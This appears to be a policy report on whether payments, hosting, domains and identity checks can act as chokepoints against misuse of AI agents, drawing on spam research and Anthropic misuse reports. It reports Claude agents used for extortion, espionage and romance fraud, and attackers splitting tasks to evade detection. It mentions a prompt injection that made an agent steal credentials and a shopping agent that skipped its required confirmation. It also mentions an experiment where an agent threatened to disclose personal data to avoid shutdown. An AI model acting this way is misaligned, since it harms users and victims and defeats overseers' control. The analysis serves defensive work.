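# Chokepoints against the misuse of AI agents: payments, computing, domains and identity

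## What is a chokepoint, and why look for one in AI-agent misuse?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, code or a payment account. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that agents usually consist of at least one generative AI model and software that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. Most people who run agents use them to write software, answer customers or buy things. Some use them to commit fraud, extort people or create fake accounts in bulk, and usually need services from companies that have no part in the crime. A chokepoint is a needed service with few suppliers, where replacing a lost supplier is slow or costly. If the misuse of agents depends on such a service, refusing to provide it could stop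 the misuse, whatever the agent writes.

Take an invented case. An operator (the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its task) tells an agent to run an online shop selling brand-name shoes at a third of the usual price. There are no shoes. The agent is to build the shop, advertise it, reassure customers who write in, and keep taking orders until the complaints catch up. In rough order, it needs:

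1. A model. The operator can pay a developer or cloud company for access to one, or download an open-weight model, which runs without its developer.
2. A server, to host the shop's pages and perhaps the agent itself.
3. Accounts for email, advertising, social media and shop software.
4. A domain, which is the shop's web address, from a registrar.
5. A way to take payment. For cards this means an acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on a seller's behalf. Small sellers usually reach one through a payment company.
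6. A way to cash out before anyone freezes the takings. The money might go through a money mule, a person whose account criminals use to move funds, or into a stablecoin, a crypto token designed to hold the value of a currency.

Every supplier on the list is an intermediary, a company whose service an activity passes through, and can refuse to provide that service. A registrar or hosting company can carry out a takedown, which is the removal or seizure of a domain, server or online service, and a bank can close the account. The effect of a refusal depends on the operator's switching cost, which is the money and time spent, and the income lost, in replacing the service. If that cost is low, the likely result is displacement, where the shop moves to another supplier and carries on.

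Criminals ran shops like this before agents could help them. *BogusBazaar* (Marx, 2024) described a network of more than 75,000 domains that had processed over a million orders since 2021, worth an estimated $50 million. Losses were lower because some payments failed. A core team managed the infrastructure, and franchisees ran the shops. The shops took payments through PayPal, Stripe and card processors. A typical server held about 200 shops, so the 22,500 domains active in April 2024 would have fitted on little more than a hundred servers, most of them in the United States.

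The hundred servers were a weaker chokepoint than they seemed because the group had automated its recovery. It could put up new shops quickly, swap domains after a takedown, and change a blocked payment page without touching the shop in front of it. Exposure hurt the business but didn't end it. Later that year, according to heise online's *38C3*, Marx and the journalist Kai Biermann reported that the network had shrunk. It had also stopped buying expired domains with good reputations and moved to cheap new ones under endings such as .xyz and .store.

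A more recent cluster of fake shops illustrates the same difference between what criminals share and what they cannot replace. Malwarebytes' *More than 100,000 fake stores are out to steal your card details* (2026) relays findings by the German security company Nebty on 118,787 domains, which Nebty calls DoppelCart. Of the shops Nebty confirmed, 96% shared identical build files and used 27 ecommerce backends, the systems behind the shop pages. Nebty infers the cluster from such common features and has not shown that one group runs it all. More than 105,000 of the shops were still active in September 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *DoppelCart Fake Online Store Network Uses More Than 119,000 Domains* (2026). Targeting 27 backends is obviously more attractive than targeting 118,787 domains, but whether the backends are a chokepoint depends on how long it takes to set up another, which the published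 findings do not include.

DoppelCart also shows that the services a shop needs depend on how it makes money. Its checkout pages steal card details and send them to the criminals' servers in real time. A shop like this can steal the details without having its own acquiring bank, so a bank's refusal to open a merchant account would not stop it. The invented shoe shop does need an acquiring bank, because it takes real payments for goods it never sends.

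### Three situations

The shoe shop's operator is dishonest, but agents can also do harm while working for honest operators. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the EU's AI Act, divides misuse into cases where malicious actors deploy their own agents and cases where they hijack other people's. In its example of the first, a group probably backed by the Chinese state reportedly used agents based on Anthropic's model Claude to run a cyber-espionage campaign. In its example of hijacking, attackers hid instructions in a website that made Google's Antigravity agent steal its own user's credentials and code and send them out.

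Sometimes nobody intends the harm. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, describes how a Washington Post journalist's shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for the required confirmation. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a more serious case from an experiment in a simulated company. An agent based on Claude read in the company's emails that its managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they called off the shutdown.

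The focus here is on dishonest operators, because refusing service is mainly a remedy against bad customers. Hijacking matters wherever a check relies on identity, because a hijacked agent uses an honest person's account, card and clean record, and a company that checks only who the customer is will let it through. Dishonest operators can also use hijacking as an excuse, since "my agent was hijacked" may be hard to disprove. Spending limits and confirmation steps look more useful than refusal against unintended harm.

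Official work on agent security often assumes that the operator is honest. In its 2026 notice, NIST asked for information about hijacked agents, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong goal. It said it was not seeking comments on using agents to carry out cyberattacks.

### Observing and excluding

Whoever controls a central service can monitor its users or exclude them, and the difference matters for anything an intermediary might do about agents. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how governments gain these two powers. New members of payment and data networks tend to join where most others already are, and the largest services become cheaper and more useful, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with legal authority over one can watch what passes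 through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The government can also bar someone from using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, has been used for both surveillance and exclusion. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, asked to see its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained them by subpoena, and investigators used the data for years to trace terrorist finance, at first in secret. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, prohibited financial messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and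 SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's negotiators made reconnection a priority in the nuclear talks that followed, which is fair evidence that the exclusion hurt Iran.

On the internet, the United States could observe a great deal because a large share of the world's data passes through American companies and data centres. But it had committed itself to keeping government out of online commerce, and it had few legal means to make technology companies cut anyone off. Farrell and Newman conclude that to exploit a hub, a state needs jurisdiction over it and institutions able to act. Even SWIFT removed Iranian banks in 2012 only under combined American and European pressure. When the two sides disagreed in 2018 and SWIFT removed Iranian banks again, European politicians began to discuss building their own payment channels.

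Farrell and Newman's theory may not fully apply to fake shops, for two reasons. First, it excludes commodity markets that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Server rental and domain registration may fit that description better than card payments do. Second, an excluded fraudster can quickly return under a new name, which the Iranian central bank could not do, so a company that wants to keep fraudsters out has to be able to recognise them.

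Banks already work under rules that combine observing with excluding. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish a customer's identity before or during service. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules are broader and require financial firms to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions. A bank that follows them might refuse to open an account for the shoe shop's operator, or open one and later notice money leaving as fast as it arrives. Denton proposes extending these rules to payments that agents make.

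### Why not simply watch the agent?

The obvious alternative is content-level monitoring, which means inspecting an agent's prompts, outputs and actions for signs of harm. The company that hosts the model sees the text, whereas a bank acting as a payment hub sees amounts, times and counterparties.

The best-known case against relying on the text is *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or attachment. A phishing email gives a deadline and asks the reader to click, as many ordinary emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where attackers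 use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

How well the shoe shop fits this argument depends on how its operator uses the agent. The shop's product descriptions, advertisements and polite replies about delivery times could all belong to an honest shop. They are fraudulent because nobody ever sends a parcel. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about text generators, but a single agent that runs the whole business has records that show orders and complaints but no supplier, and whoever hosts the model could in principle put these together. The argument still largely holds when the operator splits the work so that no one session shows the whole, or uses an open-weight model on a private machine, where there may be no outside company to look.

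Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to make some content, such as sexual images of children, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also think that a company hosting a model can catch misuse afterwards more easily than the model can refuse it beforehand, because the company can judge an account on hundreds of requests together. A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that their claim is too broad, since some safety measures do make sense at the level of the model and the right place has to be worked out case by case. That seems correct, but it leaves open where safety measures for agents should go. Gardhouse and colleagues expect content filters and refusals to work best against a single harmful request and much less well when harm builds up over the long series of actions that agents take. Educated Guesswork's *AI security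 policy* rates the guardrails on hosted models as modestly effective and notes that sophisticated users can turn to open models instead.

A payment company would not necessarily do better, because it also lacks context. In a purchase scam the victim authorises the payment, so the transaction looks legitimate to the card issuer until the victim discovers the deception, according to Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience*. Scam networks also hide the link between a fake shop and its merchant account. The bank may therefore have to wait for complaints, much as the model's host has to wait for a pattern to emerge.

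We therefore need to answer two questions. First, what must misuse pass through, such that an operator who is refused there cannot quickly go elsewhere? Second, is control at that point better than inspecting content, after counting the harm it stops, the harm it only moves elsewhere, and the lawful customers it turns away?

Few studies have tested either question directly on agents, so most of the evidence is by analogy. It comes from research on how spammers got paid, police action against criminal servers and websites, and decades of money-laundering controls. The proposals for AI draw on the same history. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents know-your-customer (KYC) screening by cloud companies as "a natural extension of its success in finance". *How to Count AIs* (2026) would have businesses verify an agent's credentials much as banks verify their customers.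 Neither proposal has been tested, and KYC's success in finance also needs checking.

Facts about who supplies a service carry over to AI agents fairly well, since a fake shop that takes card payments needs an acquiring bank whether a person or an agent runs it. Facts about how hard it is to switch suppliers carry over less safely. Part of the difficulty of recovering from a takedown used to be the labour of filling in forms, rebuilding pages and opening new accounts, and a capable agent could do much of that work itself. A refusal that set a spammer back weeks in 2010 might delay a criminal with such an agent far less.

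## How do researchers find a chokepoint, and what happens when it is closed?

The best measurements of what it takes to replace a lost supplier come from online shops that advertised by spam around 2010. The shops sold counterfeit or unlicensed medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Email companies filtered the spam, and registrars and hosting companies took down many of the sites, but the business stayed profitable. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a chokepoint by tracing everything these shops bought from other companies.

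The people who sent the spam rarely ran the shops. An affiliate program supplied the web pages, took the payments and arranged delivery. Independent advertisers, called affiliates, brought in customers and typically earned 30 to 50% of each sale. One program could therefore serve thousands of domains and several brand names.

On October 27, 2010, a network of hijacked computers called Grum sent out an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a domain registered nine days earlier with a Russian registrar. A machine in China directed the browser to a web server in Brazil, the payment page came from Turkey, and the money went to Azerigazbank, a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India. Removing any one of these suppliers would have interrupted the order, but Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know which one's removal would interrupt the whole business.

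### From a billion links to three banks

Between August and October 2010, the team gathered 969 million web links from spam. Anti-spam companies supplied many of them, and the rest came from spam-sending malware that the researchers ran under observation. Most links were repeats, so the team's software could cover the domains behind 98% of the links by visiting only a small share of them. The software grouped pages with similar content, and the researchers matched the groups to sellers, linking 69,002 domains to 45 affiliate programs and store brands.

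Anyone can look up a domain's registrar or a server's network, but no public record lists a shop's acquiring bank. The researchers found the banks by placing orders. A card issuer gave them a separate prepaid Visa card for each order and access to the transaction records, which identified the bank on the seller's side. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 received authorisation and 56 settled, meaning that the money moved. All but seven of the settled orders arrived. The team paid no program more than $277.

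The researchers then calculated how much of the spam each supplier supported, and considered how easily a shop could replace it.

| Service | Largest suppliers, by share of spam | Alternatives in 2010–11 | Cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Almost 40% at NauNet, a Russian registrar | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 a domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% at Evolva Telecom in Romania | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers | As little as $30 a month, even from a host that resisted complaints |
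| Card payments | Over 60% at Azerigazbank, and over 95% at three banks together | Few banks willing to take high-risk sellers | At least five days, plus fees and withheld income |

The registrar NauNet could have cut off almost 40% of the spam-advertised sites at once by suspending the domains it had registered, but the sellers could have bought new domains elsewhere for less than a dollar each. Earlier campaigns against registrars had mostly driven spammers to other registrars. Delivery also looked like a poor chokepoint, because the team's orders came from 13 suppliers of physical goods and the researchers guessed that there were many more.

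Banks were different because, although there were thousands of them, few would knowingly handle what the industry calls high-risk transactions. Only Visa and Mastercard reached most Western customers. Opening an account directly with a bank took days or weeks of checks. Some payment companies let sellers use the company's own banking relationship, but the researchers found none that would open an account in less than five days.

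Azerigazbank's share of the spam mostly reflects the choices of three large customers, the programs RX-Promotion, Mailien and GlavMed, which accounted for about 59% of the spam by themselves. Around January 25, 2011, all three appear to have moved to Bank Standard, also in Azerbaijan, so the bank with the largest share was evidently replaceable.

Levchenko and colleagues took some encouragement from that move, because Bank Standard was the only new bank to appear in four months of follow-up purchases. Other programs kept their banks or switched to banks already on the list. This suggests the pool of willing banks was small. But hardly anyone was yet making an organised effort to close the accounts, so the follow-up could not show how sellers would cope if someone did.

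### What a lost supplier costs

Levchenko and colleagues proposed a simple measure of the damage to the seller:

**impact = replacement cost + income lost while replacing**

A defender would compare this with the cost of taking action. The team could not estimate every term precisely, and relied on the differences being much larger than the uncertainty.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by an overlapping team, described an important part of the cost of losing a bank. Cardholders can dispute a payment months after making it, and if the seller has vanished by then, the acquiring bank has to cover the refund. Banks therefore commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller accused of a crime could lose all the money held back.

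Suppose a shop takes $10,000 a day. If it loses a domain and needs an hour to replace it, it pays $1 for the new domain and loses $417 in sales, or about $418 in total. If it loses its merchant account for five days, it loses $50,000 in sales. If the bank has also been holding back 10% of revenue, or $1,000 a day, for 180 days and keeps the money, the shop loses another $180,000. The total is $230,000, about 550 times the cost of losing the domain.

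The example counts sales rather than profit, which exaggerates the cost of the five idle days. Stefan Savage, who worked on both studies, wrote in the comments on a Krebs on Security article (2012) that pharmacy programs kept only 10 to 20% of their gross revenue. At that margin, five days without sales would cost our shop $5,000 to $10,000 in profit. The shop has already earned the $180,000, and would need 90 to 180 days of profit to replace it.

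Most of the damage therefore comes from the withheld money, which builds up as the account ages. A seller whose account has been open for ten days would forfeit only $10,000. A seller with a second account ready at another bank could avoid most of the lost sales, but would still lose whatever the first bank was holding.

This matters for the invented shoe shop, whose operator expects complaints and may plan to abandon each account within weeks. The spam shops, unlike the shoe shop, mostly delivered their goods, partly because unhappy customers would have put the shops' bank accounts at risk. *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups* (2025) followed 17 large groups of fake shops in Japanese data from May 2022 to December 2024, and found that some were active throughout while others soon vanished. But a group can last for years while using each merchant account only briefly.

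An AI agent could speed up the applications and keep spare accounts ready, but it could not make a bank finish its checks sooner or release the money early. Agents would therefore probably face the same delays.

### When the complaints began

The first study's idea about banks was still untested in 2011. It got a test when brand owners began to complain in large numbers about the shops' merchant accounts, and McCoy and colleagues observed what happened.

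In June 2011, Visa had classified online pharmacies as high-risk, demanded more checks from their banks and raised its fines. A brand owner could make a test purchase from a suspect shop and report it to the card network. The network would identify the acquiring bank and ask it to act, and the fines would increase if the sales continued. The bank could contest the complaint. According to Krebs on Security, the process did not require a judge or police officer.

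Over two years, McCoy and colleagues tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programs and 15 software programs, and 429 of them went through. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, an account that drew a complaint stopped being used within 30 days.

PharmCash, a modest-sized pharmacy program, was one of the slower cases. It had accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia when complaints arrived in mid-November 2011. Within two months it had stopped using both accounts, but it soon had a new one at each bank. After more complaints those accounts disappeared too, and PharmCash moved to two banks in China.

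To see whether complaints changed what sellers did next, the researchers looked at 233 accounts that had gone out of use, 48 of which had drawn complaints. They then recorded the result of their own next attempt to buy from the same program.

| Next purchase from the program | 185 accounts without complaints | 48 accounts with complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
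| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further successful purchase | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Programs usually lost their bank after a complaint. Only a tenth continued at the same bank with another account, compared with more than a third without a complaint. The share that stopped selling was almost the same in both groups. For 38 of the 48 accounts with complaints, the program found a way to keep taking cards.

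Moving was expensive, though. McCoy and colleagues estimated that a large program could have more than $1 million withheld, while a test purchase cost the brand owner a few tens of dollars.

The table cannot show that complaints closed the accounts, since every account in it had already gone out of use. The evidence that they did is the timing, which is fairly persuasive. The table also leaves out accounts that survived. Two programs that sold software kept their accounts through repeated complaints after they stopped selling the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse.

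### Why software sellers collapsed and pharmacies adapted

Combining the two markets hides a large difference between them. Of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, 6 led to no further successful purchase, compared with 8 of the 44 without complaints. For pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 with complaints and 26 of 141 without, so a complaint did not make a pharmacy program more likely to stop. Only 16 software accounts drew complaints, so chance could explain much of the software gap too.

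The software sellers' own messages are better evidence. In late November 2011, a program called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that the program would close while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later, someone reported that all the programs had closed.

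*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015), a survey of research on the criminal economy, identifies Microsoft as the company behind the complaints. Microsoft had pursued every program selling software, and then each new account that a program opened. Before the campaign, most of the programs took payments through the same four banks, probably through a shared payment company. Afterwards, any bank that accepted one of the programs could expect a complaint almost immediately, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had little reason to take one on.

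An unrelated Baltic banking crisis also contributed to the collapse, because it affected Latvijas Krajbanka, one of the four banks, at about the same time. The bank's troubles would have disrupted some software sales even without any complaints, but they do not explain why programs kept losing the accounts they opened elsewhere.

The pharmacy market was larger and more profitable, and the complaints covered less of it, so the programs had time to adapt. Some screened new customers more strictly to keep out test buyers. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generics, hoping to give the brand owners no grounds for complaint. Many began to misrepresent their business to the banks, and a few that lost their card accounts tried other forms of payment.

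These responses had costs of their own:

- One program began asking new customers for photo identification. An affiliate said that only about 10% of orders were now being completed.
- In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy transactions carried the correct business category. By the last two months of the study about 70% carried a false one. Many banks closed such accounts as soon as they found out, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.
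- Programs that switched to unfamiliar payment methods lost most of their customers. Savage put the fall in sales at an order of magnitude.

A pharmacy program's manager, quoted by Krebs on Security, said that from November 2011 Visa's fines were $25,000 for every domain selling certain branded drugs, and that every sizable program had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars. Savage pointed to another loss, which the impact formula leaves out. The top tenth of affiliates brought in 75 to 85% of a program's revenue, and they left when payments became unreliable, so a program that found a new bank could still have lost its best advertisers.

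### How far the closures can be trusted as evidence

Brand owners chose which sellers to target with complaints, and may have picked the largest or the easiest to identify. A large seller may find another bank more easily, or may draw more scrutiny from the banks it approaches, so it is hard to say which way this biases the comparison.

Sellers also became more suspicious of new orders. A failed order could mean that the program had lost its bank or that it had recognised a researcher. Some programs served only existing customers, so they would have looked closed to a new buyer. Both problems would make the closures look more effective than they were. Because every order used a Visa card, the data could not show what sellers earned through other payment methods.

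The most important limit in applying this to fraud by AI agents is that the shops depended on willing customers. Someone who wants cheap software and can't use a card will probably give up. Savage named two exceptions, people looking for drugs such as oxycodone and victims of ransomware, which locks a computer's files until the owner pays. Both may be desperate enough to learn an unfamiliar payment method. An AI agent that extorts money would have victims like these, but the shoe shop sells to bargain hunters, so it still needs to take cards.

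More recent work suggests that banks and payment companies are still useful places to intervene, but that money can also move by other routes. *Beyond the Prank* (2026) is a study of scambaiters, people who pose as victims to waste scammers' time and collect evidence. The scambaiters often prioritized reporting scammers' financial details to banks, because banks could quickly freeze an account or stop a transfer. They also described scams shifting towards cryptocurrency.

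For *ScamChatBot* (2024), researchers gave PayPal 743 email addresses that they had traced to scams offering to recover people's social media accounts. PayPal found accounts for 163 of them. It linked about 41% of the accounts to other kinds of fraud or risk, and blocked 33 with similar features and behaviour. A payment company can evidently connect scams that look separate from outside. But we can't tell whether PayPal was a chokepoint without knowing how quickly the scammers replaced the blocked accounts.

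### Displacement

Thomas and colleagues describe displacement as offenders changing their targets, methods or locations. The pharmacy programs' responses all fit that description. The more worrying possibility is that criminals switch to a different kind of crime.

Closing a payment chokepoint may have pushed criminals from fake antivirus software to ransomware. The fake software warned people that their computers were infected and charged them $60 to $80 for a useless fix. Three large operations took about $130 million between 2008 and 2010, mostly by card. In 2011 police, banks and security researchers froze the payments and dismantled a network that distributed the software, and the programs abruptly stopped. Ransomware became the main scheme of this type in 2012 and 2013. CryptoLocker, the best-known version, demanded payment in Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers.

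Thomas and colleagues do not show that the same people switched from fake antivirus to ransomware, and ransomware might have grown anyway. But if losing card payments did encourage the change, it pushed criminals towards a scheme that needed no merchant account and left victims with locked files. A fall in fake antivirus sales would then overstate the benefit of cutting off card payments.

Displacement can also be costly enough to reduce crime. A seller who moves from bank to bank and loses the withheld money each time may eventually run out of money or banks. *Platforms in Everything* analyses the internal records of MaxiDed, a "bulletproof" hosting provider, meaning one that rents out servers and ignores abuse complaints. MaxiDed drew on hundreds of legitimate hosting companies, so its supply chain had few chokepoints. But its profit margins were so slim that even a small rise in costs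 might have made the business unsustainable.

Two campaigns against fake accounts show why the price of replacement accounts matters. Twitter disabled several million fake accounts before their creators could sell them to spammers, but it did nothing to make new ones harder to register, and the sellers resumed business within two weeks. Google targeted the supply of cheap phone numbers that sellers used to pass its checks. This raised the price of a phone-verified Google account by 30 to 40%, though the market survived.

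Market prices like these directly measure part of the switching cost, which researchers otherwise have to estimate. They would be worth tracking as agents take over account creation, because prices should fall if labour was most of the cost but may hardly change if phone numbers were.

### Testing a concentration before acting on it

By 2015 so many researchers had found concentrations in online crime that Clayton, Moore and Christin (2015), in *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration*, reviewed the findings and proposed a procedure for deciding which ones were worth acting on. It has four steps:

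1. **Check that the concentration is real.** PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, contained about 40% of all phishing addresses but every one that imitated PayPal. Anyone relying on it would overestimate how heavily phishers concentrated on PayPal.
2. **Find out why it exists.** Criminals may share a supplier because few others will serve them. They may also share it because it is cheap, because they copied each other, or because more careful companies threw them out.
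3. **Predict the criminals' response.** If they can move to an equivalent supplier at once, closing the first will have little lasting effect.
4. **Ask whether anyone will act.** A company or police force may be able to stop a crime and have no reason to spend time on it.

The second step explains much of the difference between registrars and banks. Spammers clustered at certain registrars largely because they were cheap and convenient, and at a few banks because most banks would not take them. Clayton and colleagues add that breaking up a cluster that formed for convenience can backfire, since criminals who scatter among many suppliers are harder to track. Something similar may be happening in hosting. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) reports that the fall of the dominant bulletproof hosts has left a more fragmented market of newcomers.

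Resources that fraudsters share only for convenience can still help investigators. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) found that fraudsters reused the same simulated devices and scripts across different schemes to save money, which made the fraud easier to detect even where the payments revealed little. Removing those devices might not help much if the fraudsters can cheaply set up more. It may be better to monitor the devices, or to use them to identify many accounts and close those accounts together.

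Recent studies of scams map criminals' suppliers well but are weaker on how quickly criminals can replace them. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) linked scam reports that shared a domain, internet address, email address or phone number. In one case, it traced a network of counterfeit shops to domains and email addresses on Alibaba's cloud service and to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. This is roughly as far as Levchenko and colleagues had got before they asked what a replacement supplier would cost.

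The fourth step is easy to neglect. Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressure on individual foreign banks would work fast enough, partly because selling the goods might not be illegal in the banks' own countries. They suggested that American card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to listed acquiring banks, much as they had already done with some online gambling. Test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts. The pressure eventually came through the card networks, because brand owners wanted the sales stopped and Visa could fine the banks. Police forces may have weaker incentives. Clayton and colleagues point out that where officers earn promotion by the number of cases they solve, closing many small websites can look better than pursuing one important payment company.

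The invented shoe shop advertises real brands, so a shoe company could make a test purchase and complain. If the agent sold shoes under a made-up name, no brand owner would have a reason to investigate. The bank would then rely on customers to dispute their payments, usually after waiting for a parcel. Sellers of fake antivirus software had already learned to refund enough unhappy customers to keep disputes below the level at which their payment companies would act.

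## What does a misused AI agent need from other companies?

The spam shops needed a bank so they could take card payments from strangers. Much of the agent misuse that developers have described since 2025 makes money in other ways or isn't meant to make money. Whether banks or other companies are a chokepoint for each kind of misuse depends on what the people behind it buy, borrow or steal from them.

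Most of the detailed cases come from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse alone between March 2025 and March 2026, but it publishes only a small number of cases in detail. It describes those in its latest collection as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Anthropic can also only catch people who use Claude, so all of its cases involve a hosted model, meaning one that runs on a company's servers. They would not include someone running an open-weight model on a private machine.

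### Break-ins

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who stole data from at least 17 organisations, apparently within a month, and threatened to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. Claude scanned for weak points, collected passwords, copied files, and studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. In the ransom notes, the criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and usually gave victims two or three days to pay.

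This operation used few outside services. The criminal needed a Claude account, a computer with ordinary security-testing software, anonymous email addresses, and eventually some way to spend the Bitcoin. Anthropic's investigators found the case through their own search for suspicious activity and banned the accounts, but this could not recover data the criminal had already taken. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

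The espionage campaign that Gardhouse and colleagues mention needed even less. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state used agents to attack about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving this work.

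The operators told Claude they worked for security firms carrying out authorised tests, and split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Most of their tools were open-source programs that anyone can download. Anthropic doesn't describe any payment step. Claude also made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. But the group seems to have passed its access to victims' systems to other teams once the agents had done their work. If so, the spying may have continued after the group lost those Claude accounts.

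In a third intrusion, a lone operator combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026). An operator who already uses two developers' models can switch to the other if one developer closes the account, although the second model may be worse at the job.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist didn't need a model account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the activist targeted 42 organisations, mainly European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14. The activist then combined the stolen records with older leaks to build a service where people could look up members of a political movement by name.

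The whole campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a paid account. The keys' owners paid for the computing, and the activist's requests were mixed in with theirs. The search service was on the dark web, where a site doesn't need an address from a registrar. Anthropic disrupted the activist's use of Claude, but the month of free access shows that an account check can do little when the account belongs to somebody else.

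### Scams and fake accounts

Frauds that target the public usually need more outside companies, because the criminals have to reach many people and look trustworthy. One app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people on them and sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 users.

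The studio also hired real people, roughly one for every three invented ones. These workers made the live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude could not do. The studio used other companies' models to suggest replies for the workers and to make profile pictures. It got access to Claude through resellers in China, and designed its apps to hide some of what they did during app store review. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the other AI companies involved.

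No single conversation showed how the studio made money or that it was deceiving its users, which is the kind of missing context Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The app stores could examine the apps. The stores may also be harder to replace than the models, since most people install phone apps from Apple's or Google's store. But a studio with more than 20 apps could presumably keep operating if it lost one.

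Anthropic also removed an account used to write for about 70 fake news sites, and traced the operation to a French advertising agency. The agency apparently sold political influence to whoever paid. It registered the domains over ten weeks in mid-2025 and put all the sites on shared hosting, which helped investigators connect them. The network had 70 matching accounts on the social network X and more than 250 others for posting comments. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most drew little visible response from real readers.

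Some influence operations don't need websites. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare material for a local FM radio station, and no registrar or hosting company could have stopped the broadcasts. Acting on a tip from outside researchers, Anthropic removed the operator's account.

Some frauds depend mainly on a convincing identity. In its 2025 report, Anthropic describes North Korean workers who used Claude to invent work histories, pass interviews and then do the programming jobs they got. About 80% of their use looked like the daily work of someone with a job. They used Claude more as an assistant than as an independent agent, but they seemed unable to do the work without it. They also needed an employer to accept the false identity and pay their wages.

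### Which services are hard to replace?

The table below compares these kinds of misuse with the invented shoe shop. "Necessary" means the misuse fails without the service and a substitute is likely to be slow or expensive to find. "Replaceable" means the operator uses the service but can get it from many suppliers, or get the same result another way. The payments column covers receiving money, not buying supplies. The ratings are judgements based on these cases and the spam research, not measurements.

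| Misuse | Model access | Computing | Identity checks passed | Domains | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake shop that takes cards | Replaceable | Replaceable | Necessary | Replaceable | Necessary |
| Dating or romance fraud | Replaceable | Replaceable | Replaceable | Replaceable | Necessary |
| Fake remote employment | Replaceable | Replaceable | Necessary | Not needed | Necessary |
| Data theft and extortion | Replaceable | Replaceable | Not needed | Not needed | Necessary |
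| Espionage | Replaceable | Replaceable | Not needed | Replaceable | Not needed |
| Harassment or sabotage | Replaceable | Replaceable | Not needed | Replaceable | Not needed |
| Influence operations | Replaceable | Replaceable | Replaceable | Replaceable | Not needed |

Payments look like the best chokepoint in the first four rows but are largely irrelevant in the other three. A spy wants information and a harasser wants to hurt someone, so neither has to collect money from the victim. Sabotage would need the same kind of access as data theft, but would end in damage instead of a ransom demand. The French-speaking activist had already infected one victim's backups so that restoring the system would have let the intruder back in. An influence firm needs its clients to pay, but to its bank the payments would look like an advertising agency's fees.

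Spies and activists still buy things, and a payment company could refuse those purchases, but it would first have to pick out a $30 server rental or a software subscription from millions of ordinary ones. Someone using stolen API keys doesn't even pay for the model.

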